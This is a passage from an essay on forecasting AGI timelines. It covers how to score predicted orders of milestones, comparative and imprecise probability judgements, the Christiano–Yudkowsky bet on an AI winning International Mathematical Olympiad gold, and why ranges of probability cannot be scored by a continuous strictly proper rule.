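| A | 2032, 2034, 2039 | 2034 |
| B | 2031, 2036, 2038 | 2036 |
| C | 2033, 2035, 2037 | 2035 |

A and B have nine equally likely combinations of dates. B comes first in all three combinations where it arrives in 2031. If B arrives in 2036 or 2038, it comes first only if A arrives in 2039, which adds two more combinations. So B precedes A with probability 5/9. The same counting gives a probability of 5/9 that C precedes B, and 5/9 that A precedes C.

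A forecaster with these beliefs should expect B before A, C before B and A before C. These judgements form a circle without violating de Finetti's third axiom, because each one compares a different pair of events, such as "B before A" and "A before B". The axiom would apply if the forecaster had ranked the three milestones by their chances of arriving by a single date, and such a ranking can't form a circle.

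The forecaster can't express these judgements in a single list. The lists B–A–C, C–B–A and A–C–B each agree with two of them and contradict the third. Ordering the milestones by their medians gives A–C–B, which puts A ahead of B although B is more likely to come first. Asking for an ordered list may therefore produce an answer that misrepresents one of the forecaster's beliefs. If the forecaster is asked about each pair instead and the answers form a circle, that doesn't necessarily mean the forecaster has made a mistake.

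### Scoring an order

The simplest way to score a predicted order is to count the pairs that it gets right. Kendall's tau, a standard measure of how well two orders agree, puts this count on a scale from −1 to 1:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) ÷ all pairs.

Kokotajlo's predicted order for his four events contains six pairs. If AI became able to do 99% of all work before it could overpower humanity, and the rest of the order were correct, he would have five pairs right and one wrong. His tau would be (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A random order scores 0 on average.

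One advantage of this method is that a pair resolves as soon as either milestone is reached. With four milestones, the first one reached settles three pairs, the second settles two more and the third settles the last, so the full order is known even if the fourth is never reached.

But tau doesn't measure accuracy about dates. Suppose four milestones arrive in 2030, 2031, 2033 and 2036. A forecaster who predicted 2040, 2041, 2043 and 2046 gets a perfect 1. Another who predicted the right dates but swapped the first two gets 0.67, even though that forecast was never more than a year out and was far better for making plans.

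Including pairs whose order is obvious can also easily inflate the score. The pairs aren't independent, since one unexpectedly early milestone can put three pairs in the wrong order. And a forecaster who was 51% sure of an order gets as much credit as one who was 99% sure. Asking for the probability that X will precede Y, and scoring it like any other yes-or-no forecast, solves this last problem but brings back the numbers that the comparison was meant to avoid.

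Scoring only the pairs that have resolved so far can also be unfair. In the example where X was certain to arrive in 2030, the pair could resolve by the end of 2029 only if Y arrived in 2028. Every "X first" forecast scored on that date would therefore be wrong, even though X had a 60% chance of arriving first. As with single milestones, the remedy is to include "neither has arrived yet" among the possible answers and score the probability each forecaster gave it.

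Question writers sometimes avoid asking which of two events will happen first. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that wrote 1,499 forecasting questions. The instructions for refining each question advise against asking whether one event will happen before another, and recommend asking whether it will happen before a date. The instructions give no reason, but every question had to resolve by the end of 2025, and a question about order stays open until one of the events happens. A question about order also requires two clear definitions instead of one.

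The general approach seems to have worked, since Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of the system's questions were unresolvable, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. But they didn't test the advice about order separately. That advice makes sense for a three-month tournament but is less persuasive for AGI, where a question about which of two milestones comes first might resolve decades before anyone knows both dates.

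### Scoring comparisons of confidence

A forecast that one claim is more likely than another to come true by a set date needs a different score. Raidl and Spohn (2020), in *An Accuracy Argument in Favor of Ranking Theory*, explain one that Branden Fitelson and David McCarthy proposed in 2014. Once the date has passed, forecasters get a penalty of 2 each time they ranked a false claim above a true one, and 1 each time they tied a true claim with a false one. Other comparisons get no penalty.

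The penalty of 2 may look arbitrary, but it is the only value that encourages honesty. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that only X will have arrived by the end of 2030 and a 20% chance that only Y will have. If both or neither arrive, the comparison costs nothing. The expected penalties are

- for ranking X above Y: 2 × 0.20 = 0.40;
- for calling it a tie: 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50;
- for ranking Y above X: 2 × 0.30 = 0.60.

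The honest ranking has the lowest expected penalty. If the larger penalty were 3, ranking X above Y would have an expected penalty of 0.60, and the forecaster would do better to claim a tie. If it were 1, nobody would report a real tie, because with a 25% chance of each ordering, claiming a tie would have an expected penalty of 0.50 and either ranking only 0.25.

This measure can detect when a forecaster is ten years late on everything, if it includes comparisons between each claim and its opposite. In the earlier example, the late forecaster expected the first milestone in 2040 and presumably thought it would probably not arrive by the end of 2035. It arrived in 2030, so that comparison adds 2 points to the total penalty. Fitelson and McCarthy's total covers every possible pair of claims, including opposites. A questionnaire limited to which of two milestones is likelier would miss the error.

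Fitelson and McCarthy hoped to use the measure to show which rankings are rational. A ranking fails their test if some other ranking would do at least as well whatever happened and better in at least one case. They proved that every ranking that fits a set of probabilities passes, as long as no possibility has probability zero. They proved only a weaker converse, that a ranking that passes must fit a Dempster–Shafer belief function. These functions are looser than probabilities because the numbers for two exclusive events can add up to less than the number for "one or the other".

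Raidl and Spohn object that the requirement of honesty already assumes probabilities, because it defines an honest ranking as one that follows them. They construct a rival measure that also rewards correct comparisons, and show that the rankings that pass under it are exactly those of Spohn's "ranking theory", a non-probabilistic theory that grades belief in whole numbers. They claim only that one can find an accuracy measure to support each theory of belief, not that theirs is better. This is a serious objection to using accuracy to prove that beliefs should follow probabilities, but it matters less for scoring forecasters like Ana and Ben, who already think in probabilities.

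### Betting on opposite sides

As Konek explains, de Finetti and Savage thought that being more confident in X than in Y roughly means preferring a dollar bet on X to a dollar bet on Y.

Two people can bet on a forecast without either of them knowing their exact probability. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if Ana and Ben's milestone arrives by the end of 2030. Ana thinks the ticket is worth $30 and Ben thinks it is worth $10, so she should want to buy it from him at any price in between. At $20, each expects to gain $10. To agree to that price, Ana only has to think that the chance of arrival is greater than 1 in 5, and Ben that it is smaller.

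The price therefore shows very little about either person's view. Long bets also tie up money. In 2022, a reader trading on a play-money market about AI and mathematics thought the price was a bargain, but noticed that the stake would be locked up for years. Betting on AGI is even more awkward, because someone who expects it to end the world may see little value in winning.

### The Olympiad wager

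In November 2021, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, disagreed about how abruptly AI would advance and wanted a prediction that could test their views. Without giving probabilities, Yudkowsky named several events that he thought were likelier on Christiano's view than on his own, including someone spending $10 trillion on training a single AI model. This didn't lead to a bet, because Christiano didn't expect anyone to spend that much until after humanity had dealt with the danger from AI.

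Christiano and Yudkowsky found that they disagreed about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. Metaculus users were giving about an 8% chance that AI would meet a strict version of the gold-medal challenge by 2025, and Yudkowsky said his own figure was at least 16%. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records Christiano's forecast of 8% for an AI winning gold at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. He gave 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem at one of them, which he would normally take to be the sixth. Yudkowsky gave no figure for that.

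The two men's forecasts for gold were for slightly different events. Yudkowsky spoke of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano meant a system built before the contest. Christiano also gave a figure below 4% early in the conversation. He later explained on the page of the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he hadn't yet looked at the problems and medal cutoffs, and that doing so led him to raise it.

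The stake was credibility. Treating Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16%, Christiano offered him one "bit" of credit if an AI won gold, and claimed an eighth of a bit for himself if none did. The amounts come from the ratios of their probabilities:

log₂(0.16 ÷ 0.08) = 1 and log₂(0.92 ÷ 0.84) ≈ 0.13.

These are differences in base-2 log score. A reader who initially trusted both men equally should trust Yudkowsky 67% if there is a gold, but Christiano only 52% if there isn't.

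Betting money would have produced the same ratios. Suppose each starts with $1,000 and stakes the amount that maximises the expected logarithm of his wealth. Their bets match at a price of 12%, the average of their probabilities. If there is a gold, Yudkowsky ends up with $1,333 and Christiano with $667, a ratio of 2 to 1. If there is no gold, Christiano ends up with $1,045 and Yudkowsky with $955, a ratio of about 1.1 to 1.

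In July 2025 OpenAI announced that one of its systems had reached gold-medal standard at that year's Olympiad. One commenter under Christiano's post thought this didn't yet meet the terms of the bet. The market's rules required either Christiano or Yudkowsky to acknowledge a success, and another commenter soon reported that it had resolved to yes, "with Paul confirming". Because the result came at the contest itself, the difference between their two deadlines didn't matter. Christiano's other forecast held up, since OpenAI's system solved the first five problems but not the sixth.

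Yudkowsky won, but he had given gold only a 16% chance. His Brier score is 0.71 and Christiano's is 0.85, both far worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored. Christiano's 8% was close to the 8.6% that experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave to a similar question. A commenter under the post who guessed 30%, and called it just an intuition, did better than either man, with a score of 0.49. Winning a bet shows only that a forecaster was closer to the truth than one other person, and both may have been badly wrong.

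The amount of credit Yudkowsky deserves is also debatable. One commenter thought a win for him should multiply the weight given to his views relative to Christiano's by about 1.05 instead of 2, because neither man had studied the question for long. Christiano largely agreed and moved his remark about doubling the weight into a footnote. He also said the forecast mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in, and had little bearing on their deeper disagreements.

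He had, however, written down how a gold would change his other views. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt advance in AI, from 30% to perhaps 50%. If the chance of a gold was 8%, then not seeing one should have lowered the 2040 probability to (25 − 0.08 × 40) ÷ 0.92, or about 23.7%, because the average of the two updated probabilities, weighted by the chance of each outcome, must equal the original 25%.

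Few people who bet on AI write down such a plan. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a similar bet and names Zvi as the judge of any dispute. Michael Vassar, who took the other side, asked how winning such bets could change people's minds. After Christiano's bet was settled, one reader admitted losing track of which views of AI had led Christiano and his opponent to disagree.

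## Ranges of probability: the case for and against

De Finetti's fourth axiom requires forecasters to judge either that one of any two events is likelier or that both are equally likely. Suppose a reader has studied Ana's and Ben's forecasts and can't say whether the milestone is likelier to arrive by the end of 2036 than to arrive later or never. Ana thinks it is and Ben thinks it isn't. The reader has no good reason to side with either, but doesn't believe the two possibilities are exactly equally likely. This is irrational under the fourth axiom, but people who reject the axiom think the reader may be reasonable, and they describe the reader's opinion with a range of probabilities.

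### Opinions as sets of curves

The usual way to define a range is to give the reader a set of cumulative curves instead of one. The reader counts one claim as likelier than another only if every curve in the set makes it likelier. If the curves rank the two claims differently, the reader doesn't rank them. In *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni (2025) explains that this works because some set of probabilities fits a person's comparisons if those comparisons satisfy axioms much like de Finetti's, without the fourth but with an extra consistency requirement.

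Suppose the reader's set consists of Ana's curve and Ben's. If we join their stated figures with straight lines, Ana's curve gives a 65% probability of arrival by the end of 2036 and Ben's gives 35%, so the reader's credence is 35–65%.

| Comparison | Ana | Ben | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival by the end of 2030, or later/never | 30% and 70% | 10% and 90% | Later/never is likelier |
| Arrival by the end of 2036, or later/never | 65% and 35% | 35% and 65% | No ranking |
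| Arrival by the end of 2050, or later/never | 90% and 10% | 75% and 25% | Arrival is likelier |
| Arrival in 2029–2030, or in 2041–2050 | 20% and 10% | 6% and 25% | No ranking |

A set of curves contains more information than the ranges do. The reader's range is 10–30% for arrival by the end of 2030 and 20–50% by the end of 2032. These ranges overlap, so they don't show on their own which is more likely. But both curves are higher in 2032, as they must be. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues against the idea of ranges but agrees that sets represent it better than intervals do.

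A reader with two curves has only two probabilities for 2036, not a range. Theorists usually add every weighted average of the curves to get the full range between them. This doesn't change any verdict in the table, because if Ana and Ben agree on a ranking, every average of their curves gives the same ranking.

When new evidence comes in, the reader updates each curve separately in the usual way. If the milestone hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, Ana's probability for 2036 falls to (65 − 30) ÷ 70 = 50%, and Ben's falls to (35 − 10) ÷ 90 = 28%. The reader's range is then 28–50%.

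### How a range differs from an uncertain forecast

A forecast can be very uncertain and still use exact probabilities. A reader who averages Ana's and Ben's curves gets an 80% interval about 30 years wide, but gives exactly 50% to arrival by the end of 2036. DiGiovanni objects to this exactness in AI forecasts, not to narrow intervals. In his view, even a forecaster with an interval a century wide could choose a median far more exactly than the evidence allows.

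A range also differs from doubt about what your own credence is. *Vague Credence* (Lyon 2015) takes this distinction from the philosopher Isaac Levi. Suppose someone gives you five seconds to say how likely it is that 1,000 fair coin tosses will produce exactly 425 heads. You might say "less than 1%" because you are short of time, although you know a formula that would give you an exact answer (about 1 in 3 million). Lyon compares this to weighing a marble on poor scales. Other opinions may be more like clouds, which have no exact edge to measure.

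Slight new evidence can help distinguish an exact 50% from a range. Suppose a new benchmark result is 1.1 times as likely if the milestone will arrive by the end of 2036 as it is otherwise. A reader at exactly 50% moves to 52% and should now say that arrival by then is more likely than not. Ana moves from 65% to 67% and Ben from 35% to 37%, so a reader who holds both curves still can't say whether arrival by then is more likely than not. To bring Ben to 50%, the result would have to be 65 ÷ 35, or about 1.86, times as likely.

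Philosophers call a small extra reason of this kind a mild sweetening. In DiGiovanni's example, a person has no idea whether a pause in AI development would make a catastrophe more or less likely. An open letter in favour of a pause then grows from 34,000 signatures to 40,000. If the person had been at exactly 50%, the extra signatures should have been enough to make them think a pause was more likely to lower the risk than raise it, which seems too easy.

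You can run a similar test on yourself by changing the date. If you can't say whether the milestone is more likely than not to arrive by the end of 2036, you can try the end of 2037. For someone who holds the average of Ana's and Ben's curves, the probability rises from 50% to 54%, so the answer should now be clear. Someone who holds both curves has no answer for any date between the end of 2032 and the end of 2040.

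Being unable to answer the question for each of several consecutive years doesn't prove that you have a range, because you may have an exact median that you haven't worked out yet. One critic of DiGiovanni explains the letter example this way. The critic would waver at both 34,000 and 40,000 signatures, but only because a few more minutes of thought can change an opinion more than 6,000 extra signatures can. DiGiovanni has since said that he meant the example to show what ranges imply, not to argue for them.

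### Why AGI dates might call for ranges

The case for ranges starts from differences in the quality of evidence. If a biased coin has landed heads in 83% of thousands of tosses, you should be about 83% confident of heads next time. You know almost nothing about whether the number of people born in 1984 was even, but 50% is clearly right. Elga contrasts these cases with one in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. You have no statistics or symmetry to help you estimate the probability that the next object will be toothpaste, and 18%, 54% and 91% all seem arbitrary.

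Lyon gives a tidier example of an urn containing 100 balls, of which 30 are black and 70 are red or blue in an unknown proportion. Your credence that a ball drawn at random is black should be 30%. For blue, you know only that the probability is between 0% and 70%. Some philosophers say your credence may be any number in that range, and others say it should be the whole range.

DiGiovanni applied this reasoning to AGI dates in an online discussion of the forecasts behind *AI 2027*. His argument there has roughly four steps.

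1. Forecasts of AGI depend partly on intuitive estimates, and intuitions are only as reliable as whatever produces them.
2. Forecasters get very little feedback about AGI itself, which is unprecedented, complex and possibly a long way off. Well-informed people also keep disagreeing about it.
3. So nobody has good reason to think that their intuitions about AGI are accurate to a high degree of precision.
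4. An exact median or probability therefore claims more than the evidence supports, and forecasters should give a range.

He suggests noticing when you hesitate between two values. If you are choosing a median for some quantity in a model and can't find a reason to prefer 40 to 50, or have reasons for each that you can't weigh against each other, he advises keeping the whole range from 40 to 50.

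Some comparisons are still possible. If DiGiovanni had to choose between 2030 and 2060 as his median for AGI, he would trust his intuition that AI is advancing too fast for 2060. He says he trusts this intuition only because he has read a lot of research on timelines and made cautious projections of his own, so a newcomer with the same feeling should not rely on it.

Even this modest judgement can be challenged. A forecaster who accepted all of the median LEAP expert's figures would have an unconditional median of about 2057. If persistent disagreement is a reason to widen a range, it's not obvious why DiGiovanni's range should stop before the dates that many experts favour.

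### Does forecasters' record justify exact numbers?

An obvious objection to the second and third steps is that forecasters have had some success with increasingly novel questions. The best of them have done much better than chance on geopolitical questions using exact probabilities. A participant in the discussion thought that AI might be the most unprecedented event anyone has tried to predict, but that it differed from other events only in degree.

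DiGiovanni agrees that it is a matter of degree, and says the range should be wider for more novel questions. He replies that the record shows only that people can be precise up to a point in certain fields. It doesn't show that adding another decimal place always helps, or how much precision carries over to AGI. He also cites Philip Tetlock, who ran much of the research on forecasting accuracy and found that the accuracy of experts' predictions fell towards chance about five years out.

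The critic who discussed the signatures was writing for a competition about a broader version of DiGiovanni's argument, according to which people who want to do the most good for everyone, including in the far future, have no reason to prefer one action to another. Tremlett and DiGiovanni (2026) invited questions in *AMA* to help entrants understand this argument. According to the critic, DiGiovanni's reasoning would also rule out using good forecasts up to 2025 as evidence about forecasts for 2027, because nobody has yet tested forecasters on 2027 either. The critic sees no place to draw a line on the continuous scale from dice through geopolitics to the far future.

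This is a good objection to the claim that forecasting works up to some point and then stops working. It is a weaker objection to the claim that ranges should widen gradually, which doesn't require a cutoff. The record on AI supports that weaker claim. Forecasters scored fairly well on the following year's benchmarks, which gives us some reason to trust exact numbers for benchmarks. It gives us hardly any reason to trust exact medians for AGI, because forecasters with early and late AGI dates scored about equally well. A later section covers how rounding forecasters' numbers affects their accuracy.

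### Why not average the possibilities?

The fourth step is the most disputed. An engineer with an unreliable thermometer can average several readings to get a best estimate and admit that it may be off by a few degrees, instead of reporting a range. Likewise, a reader who distrusts both Ana and Ben could give their forecasts equal weight and settle on 50% for 2036.

DiGiovanni answers that there is often no single way to give the possibilities equal weight. Averaging Ana's and Ben's curves gives a 20% chance of arrival by the end of 2030, while averaging their quantiles gives 17%. The problem also arises inside a forecasting model. Suppose a milestone requires a thousandfold increase in computing power, and all you know is that computing power will grow by a constant factor between 2 and 4 each year. The milestone takes 10 years to reach if computing power doubles each year and 5 if it quadruples.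 If you treat every growth factor as equally likely, your median factor is 3 and your median wait is 6.3 years. If you treat every wait from 5 to 10 years as equally likely, your median wait is 7.5 years.

You could choose between these methods by intuition. DiGiovanni grants that the number you would give if forced to pick one may be better than other exact numbers, but he denies that this makes it better than a range. Intuitions about an unfamiliar subject can be worse than random guessing, as undergraduates' forecasts were in one of Tetlock's studies. If you don't know whether your intuition is that unreliable, you may have no basis for deciding how much weight to give it.

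One *AI 2027* forecaster agreed that nobody can determine the models' inputs precisely and that people will go on disagreeing about them, but thought the models were still worth building because they offered new ways to think about the problem and made the reasoning easier to follow. DiGiovanni welcomed the openness, but said that if the right belief is a range, publishing an exact curve misrepresents it. He would prefer a numerical but imprecise forecast.

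### Where the range should end

Both endpoints of a range look as arbitrary as a single number. If the evidence gives no reason to prefer 50% to 51%, it also seems to give no reason to prefer 35–65% to 34–66%.

DiGiovanni concedes that any exact endpoints are partly arbitrary. He thinks real beliefs are vague, so a set of curves only approximates them, though better than a single curve does. Having to make some arbitrary choices doesn't justify making them all arbitrarily. Lyon similarly treats sets as imperfect models of vague opinions. Smith (2023), in *Interpreting Imprecise Probabilities*, sees a deeper problem. A model needs an account of which of its features correspond to something real, and Smith argues that nobody has a workable account for sets of probabilities.

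A range can leave open whether an event is more likely than not while still being closer to one answer, which an exact number can't do. For arrival by the end of 2038, Ana's probability is 72.5% and Ben's is 42.5%. Evidence of 1.35 to 1 in favour of arrival would bring every curve to at least 50%, while bringing every curve down to 50% or lower would take evidence of 2.6 to 1 against. The reader therefore can't conclude that arrival by then is more likely than not, but is closer to that conclusion than to the opposite one.

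The endpoints of a range depend entirely on the most extreme members of the set. For example, one forum writer put the probability of AGI by the end of 2034 at less than 0.02%. Giving that view 5% of the weight in an average would barely change the average, but including it in a set at all would stretch the set's range down almost to zero.

Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would save $100 million if the milestone arrived by the end of 2034. Ana gives that a 57.5% chance, so she expects a net gain of $56.5 million. Using the forum writer's figure, the expected result is a loss of $980,000. A reader whose set includes both probabilities would have no firm view on whether to take the precaution. People who use sets must therefore decide which opinions are too unreasonable to include, and a small difference in trust can change the answer completely. Scoring also doesn't discourage them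 from choosing convenient endpoints, because no ordinary scoring rule rewards honest ranges the way the Brier score rewards honest single numbers. The next section explains why.

Updating each curve separately causes a related problem. If nothing has arrived by the end of 2030, the evidence favours Ben's forecast over Ana's by 1.29 to 1, and someone who averages their curves should give Ben more weight. But the reader with a set gave them no weights, so there are no weights to adjust. In the earlier case of 100 milestones, ten arrive by the end of 2030, as Ben predicted. If the milestones are independent, the evidence favours Ben's forecast by more than 100,000 to 1, yet Ana's curve is still in the set. The reader could add a rule for discarding curves that have predicted badly, but that would require another arbitrary number as the cutoff.

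### Choosing with a range

A person with one probability curve can choose the option with the highest expected value, but with several curves, the best option can depend on which curve they use. Suppose a bet pays the reader $1 if the milestone arrives by the end of 2036 and costs $1 if it doesn't. The reader's expected gain is $0.30 using Ana's probability of 0.65, but using Ben's probability of 0.35, the reader should expect to lose $0.30.

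The simplest rule for such cases, maximality, forbids an option only if another option has a higher expected value on every curve in the set. Taking the bet is better on Ana's curve and refusing it is better on Ben's, so the reader may do either. If the deadline were the end of 2030, Ana would expect to lose $0.40 and Ben $0.80, so the reader would have to refuse. With a deadline of 2050, Ana would expect to gain $0.80 and Ben $0.50, so the reader would have to accept.

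A common objection is that the reader must still take or decline the 2036 bet, and that this choice reveals a credence. Someone who takes it acts as if arrival were at least 50% likely, whatever they claim to believe.

DiGiovanni replies that people can choose for reasons other than expected value. The reader might refuse the bet because they dislike gambling. A researcher who can't tell whether a ten-year project will produce results before AGI arrives might take it on out of duty to the people it would help, without secretly believing that AGI will come late.

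Adding a small bonus shows that the reader is not just indifferent to the 2036 bet. Someone with an exact credence of 50% expects to break even on the original bet, so they should accept if offered an extra $0.10 for taking it. The reader may still refuse, because on Ben's curve the bet still has an expected loss of $0.20. Maximality requires the reader to accept only if the bonus exceeds $0.30. No single probability would make both the original bet and the one with the $0.10 bonus optional.

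Maximality can be extremely permissive when the set of probabilities is wide. Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher whom DiGiovanni discusses, argues that it permits giving to either a malaria charity or one that grants wishes to sick children. Saving lives affects population, which affects economic growth, natural resources, wild animals and perhaps the long-run future, and plausible probabilities for these effects can favour either charity. DiGiovanni accepts the result but blames it on trying to count every distant consequence. He points out that maximality still rules out walking into the road without looking, because every plausible probability curve makes that more dangerous than using the pavement.

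### Elga's two bets

Elga objects that a person with a range of probabilities can turn down free money. He describes two bets on the same claim, which here is that Ana and Ben's milestone will arrive by the end of 2036.

| | If it arrives by then | If it doesn't | Ana expects | Ben expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 | −$1.25 | +$6.25 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 | +$6.25 | −$1.25 |
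| Both | win $5 | win $5 | +$5 | +$5 |

Suppose someone offers the reader Bet A and then Bet B. The reader knows in advance that both offers are coming, learns nothing about AI in between and cares only about money. Under maximality each bet is optional, so the reader may refuse both, even though taking both would have guaranteed $5. A person with an exact credence can't make this mistake, because Bet A is worth taking at any credence below 60% and Bet B at any credence above 40%, so at least one of them is always worth taking.

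Elga considers several rules that might prevent the mistake, rejects them all, and concludes that perfectly rational people have exact credences. One rule would have the reader bet as if at the midpoint of the range, 50%. The evidence would then dictate an exact price for every bet, so there would be little point in objecting to exact probabilities. Another would have the reader narrow the range to 60–65% after refusing Bet A, which would make Bet B compulsory. The reader would then be changing their mind about AI because they had refused a bet, which Elga compares to becoming more confident of rain because you chose to wear a raincoat.

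A more natural suggestion is to judge the bets together. On every curve, refusing both is worse than taking both, so the reader should plan from the start to take B if they refuse A, and stick to that plan. Elga objects that once A is gone, B offers the same gains and losses as it would if nobody had offered A, so the earlier refusal shouldn't matter to a reader who cares only about money. He thinks a bare rule against breaking plans is no better than a superstition.

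Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp* also disputes Elga's argument. DiGiovanni rejects the assumption that only future consequences should count, and so allows earlier choices to limit later ones.

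In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga accepts that one rule he had dismissed escapes his argument. Under this rule, people choose the option whose lowest expected value, across all their curves, is highest. A reader who follows it will refuse Bet B after refusing Bet A, because B alone has an expected value of −$1.25 on Ben's curve, but will take B after taking A, to be sure of $5. Looking ahead, the reader sees that taking A leads to $5 and refusing it leads to nothing, and so takes both.

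Nobody is likely to offer these exact bets on AGI, but a charitable foundation might face a similar choice. Suppose one grant does a lot of good if AGI comes early and wastes some money otherwise, and another does the reverse. If the foundation assesses them separately, it could reject each because its value is unclear, even though making both would be worthwhile whenever AGI arrives. A foundation that uses a range of probabilities can avoid this mistake as easily as any other, by assessing the two grants together.

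### Ranges that widen with learning

A range can sensibly widen when you learn something new. In Lyon's example, a trustworthy friend tells you the urn contains 30 to 60 blue balls, which narrows your range for blue from 0–70% to 30–60%. If an even more trustworthy friend then convinces you that the first was lying, your range goes back to roughly 0–70%. But in cases of dilation, a range widens whatever you learn.

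The philosopher Roger White used a case of this kind to argue against ranges. In a version with Ana's and Ben's figures, a reader in January 2037 has heard no news for ten years and still has a range of 35–65% for arrival by the end of 2036. A friend who knows the answer covers both sides of a fair coin with stickers, then writes the true answer ("arrived" or "not arrived") on the heads side and the false answer on the tails side. The friend tosses the coin, and it lands with "arrived" facing up.

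Before looking, the reader was exactly 50% confident of heads. The coin shows "arrived", so it landed heads if the milestone arrived and tails if it didn't. Heads therefore has the same probability as arrival, which is 65% on Ana's curve and 35% on Ben's. If the coin had shown "not arrived", the two probabilities would have been swapped. Either way, the reader's credence in heads goes from exactly 50% to a range of 35–65%, and the reader knew beforehand that this would happen.

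White finds this absurd. Seeing the word "arrived" doesn't seem to give the reader any evidence about whether a fair coin landed heads, so that credence should stay at 50%. It doesn't seem to give any evidence about the milestone either, since the friend would have written the word on one side or the other either way. But after the toss the two credences must be equal, which is impossible if one is exactly 50% and the other is still 35–65%.

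Defenders of ranges reply that the word matters because it ties the coin to a question on which the reader has no exact opinion. Ana would become 65% confident of heads on seeing "arrived", and nobody would call that absurd. The reader can't decide whether Ana's reaction or Ben's is right, so the reader's credence in heads becomes as imprecise as their credence in arrival.

This is a fair defence of the widening, but the effect on decisions is harder to accept. Suppose the reader can take a bet that wins $1.10 on heads and loses $1 on tails. Before the reader looks at the coin, the bet is worth $0.05 on every curve. Afterwards, it is worth about $0.37 on one curve and −$0.27 on the other, whichever word came up. A reader who follows the cautious rule that Elga's argument does not refute would then refuse the bet. Knowing this in advance, the reader would pay up to $0.05 not to look. Elga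 mentions this willingness to pay to avoid relevant information as a known drawback of the rule.

Ana and Ben would both choose to look. Each would take the bet if the word made heads 65% likely and refuse it if the word made heads 35% likely, so looking raises the bet's expected value from $0.05 to $0.18. The reader has only their two curves and the averages between them, yet would pay to avoid information that Ana and Ben would both want.

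## Can a range of probabilities be scored?

A reader who holds both Ana's curve and Ben's gives a range of 10–30% to arrival by the end of 2030. After 2030, anyone can calculate Brier scores for Ana's 30% and Ben's 10%, and the reader might reasonably ask for a score too. Under a strictly proper rule, the reader would expect a worse score from reporting anything other than 10–30%, such as 20%, 5–40% or 0–100%.

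### Some natural attempts

The obvious method is to average the scores of the range's two ends, but then a reader who cares about the score should never report the range. If the milestone arrives, the ends of a 10% to 30% range score 0.81 and 0.49, which average 0.65. If it doesn't, they score 0.01 and 0.09, which average 0.05. A single forecast of 20% scores 0.64 or 0.04, which is better in both cases because lower scores are better.

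The same thing happens with every range. Let m be the midpoint, h half the width and x the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. The average of the two scores is

½(m − h − x)² + ½(m + h − x)² = (m − x)² + h².

The term (m − x)² is the midpoint's own Brier score, so the range always scores worse than its midpoint by the square of half its width. For 10–30% the gap is 0.1², or 0.01, and for 0–100% it is 0.25. Averaging over every point in the range, instead of just the ends, cuts the gap to a third of that size.

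A more generous rule would score only the point in the range nearest the outcome. A forecast of 10–30% would then score 0.49 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. But a forecast of 0–100% would get a perfect 0 on every question, so forecasters would have no reason to give a narrower range. Scoring the midpoint avoids this problem, but it gives 10–30% the same score as 0–40% or a plain 20%.

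Judging many questions at once doesn't help much. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) counts a set of ranges as calibrated if the number of events that happen lies between the sum of the low ends and the sum of the high ends. If the reader gives 10–30% to each of 100 milestones, anything from 10 to 30 arrivals by the end of 2030 will pass. Saying 0–100% every time always passes. Mistakes can also cancel out. Suppose a forecaster gives 80–100% to 50 claims that all turn out false and 0–20% to 50 claims that all turn out true. The limits are 40 and 60, and 50 events happen, so the forecaster passes despite being wrong about every claim. Checking each group of similar ranges separately would catch those mistakes, but not a forecaster who always says 0–100%.

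### Why no continuous rule works

In *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (2011), the statisticians Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proposed a version of the Brier score for forecasts with separate lower and upper probabilities. The following year they published a proof that no scoring rule for probability ranges can be continuous and strictly proper while giving each forecast a single real number as its score. A rule is continuous if a slight change to either end of the range changes the score only slightly.

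The core of the argument takes three steps.

1. Suppose two different ranges have the same penalty if the milestone arrives. Whichever has the lower penalty if it doesn't arrive is at least as good in both cases, so a person who holds the other range has no reason to report it. A strictly proper rule must therefore give every range a different penalty for arrival.
2. Pick any three ranges and call the one with the middle penalty M. You can get from the lowest-penalty range to the highest-penalty one by adjusting the two ends a little at a time, and you can choose a route that never passes through M.
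3. The penalty changes continuously along that route, so somewhere on the way it equals M's penalty. M therefore shares its penalty with another range, which step 1 ruled out.

This argument doesn't apply to exact probabilities because an exact probability is a single number, and you can't move it gradually from 10% to 30% without passing through 20%. A range has two ends that can be adjusted separately, so you can move gradually from one range to another without passing through a given range in between.

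The averaging rule illustrates the clash. If the milestone arrives, a range of 10–30% and an exact forecast of 19.4% both receive a penalty of 0.65. If it doesn't arrive, the range receives 0.05 and the exact forecast 0.038.

You can also see the problem on a graph, with the penalty for arrival along the bottom and the penalty for non-arrival up the side. Under the Brier score, the exact forecasts form a curve that runs from (1, 0) for 0% to (0, 1) for 100%. It passes through (0.64, 0.04) for 20% and bows towards the corner at (0, 0), where a perfect forecast would be. A rule for ranges has to put 10–30% somewhere on this graph:

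- **Beyond the curve, away from the corner.** Some exact forecast then does better in both cases. The averaging rule puts the range here, at (0.65, 0.05).
- **Between the curve and the corner.** The range then does better than some exact forecast in both cases, so people who hold that exact credence should report the range instead. The best-point rule puts it here, at (0.49, 0.01), where it beats an honest 20%.
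- **On the curve.** The range then has the same penalties as an exact forecast, so the score can't tell them apart. The midpoint rule does this.

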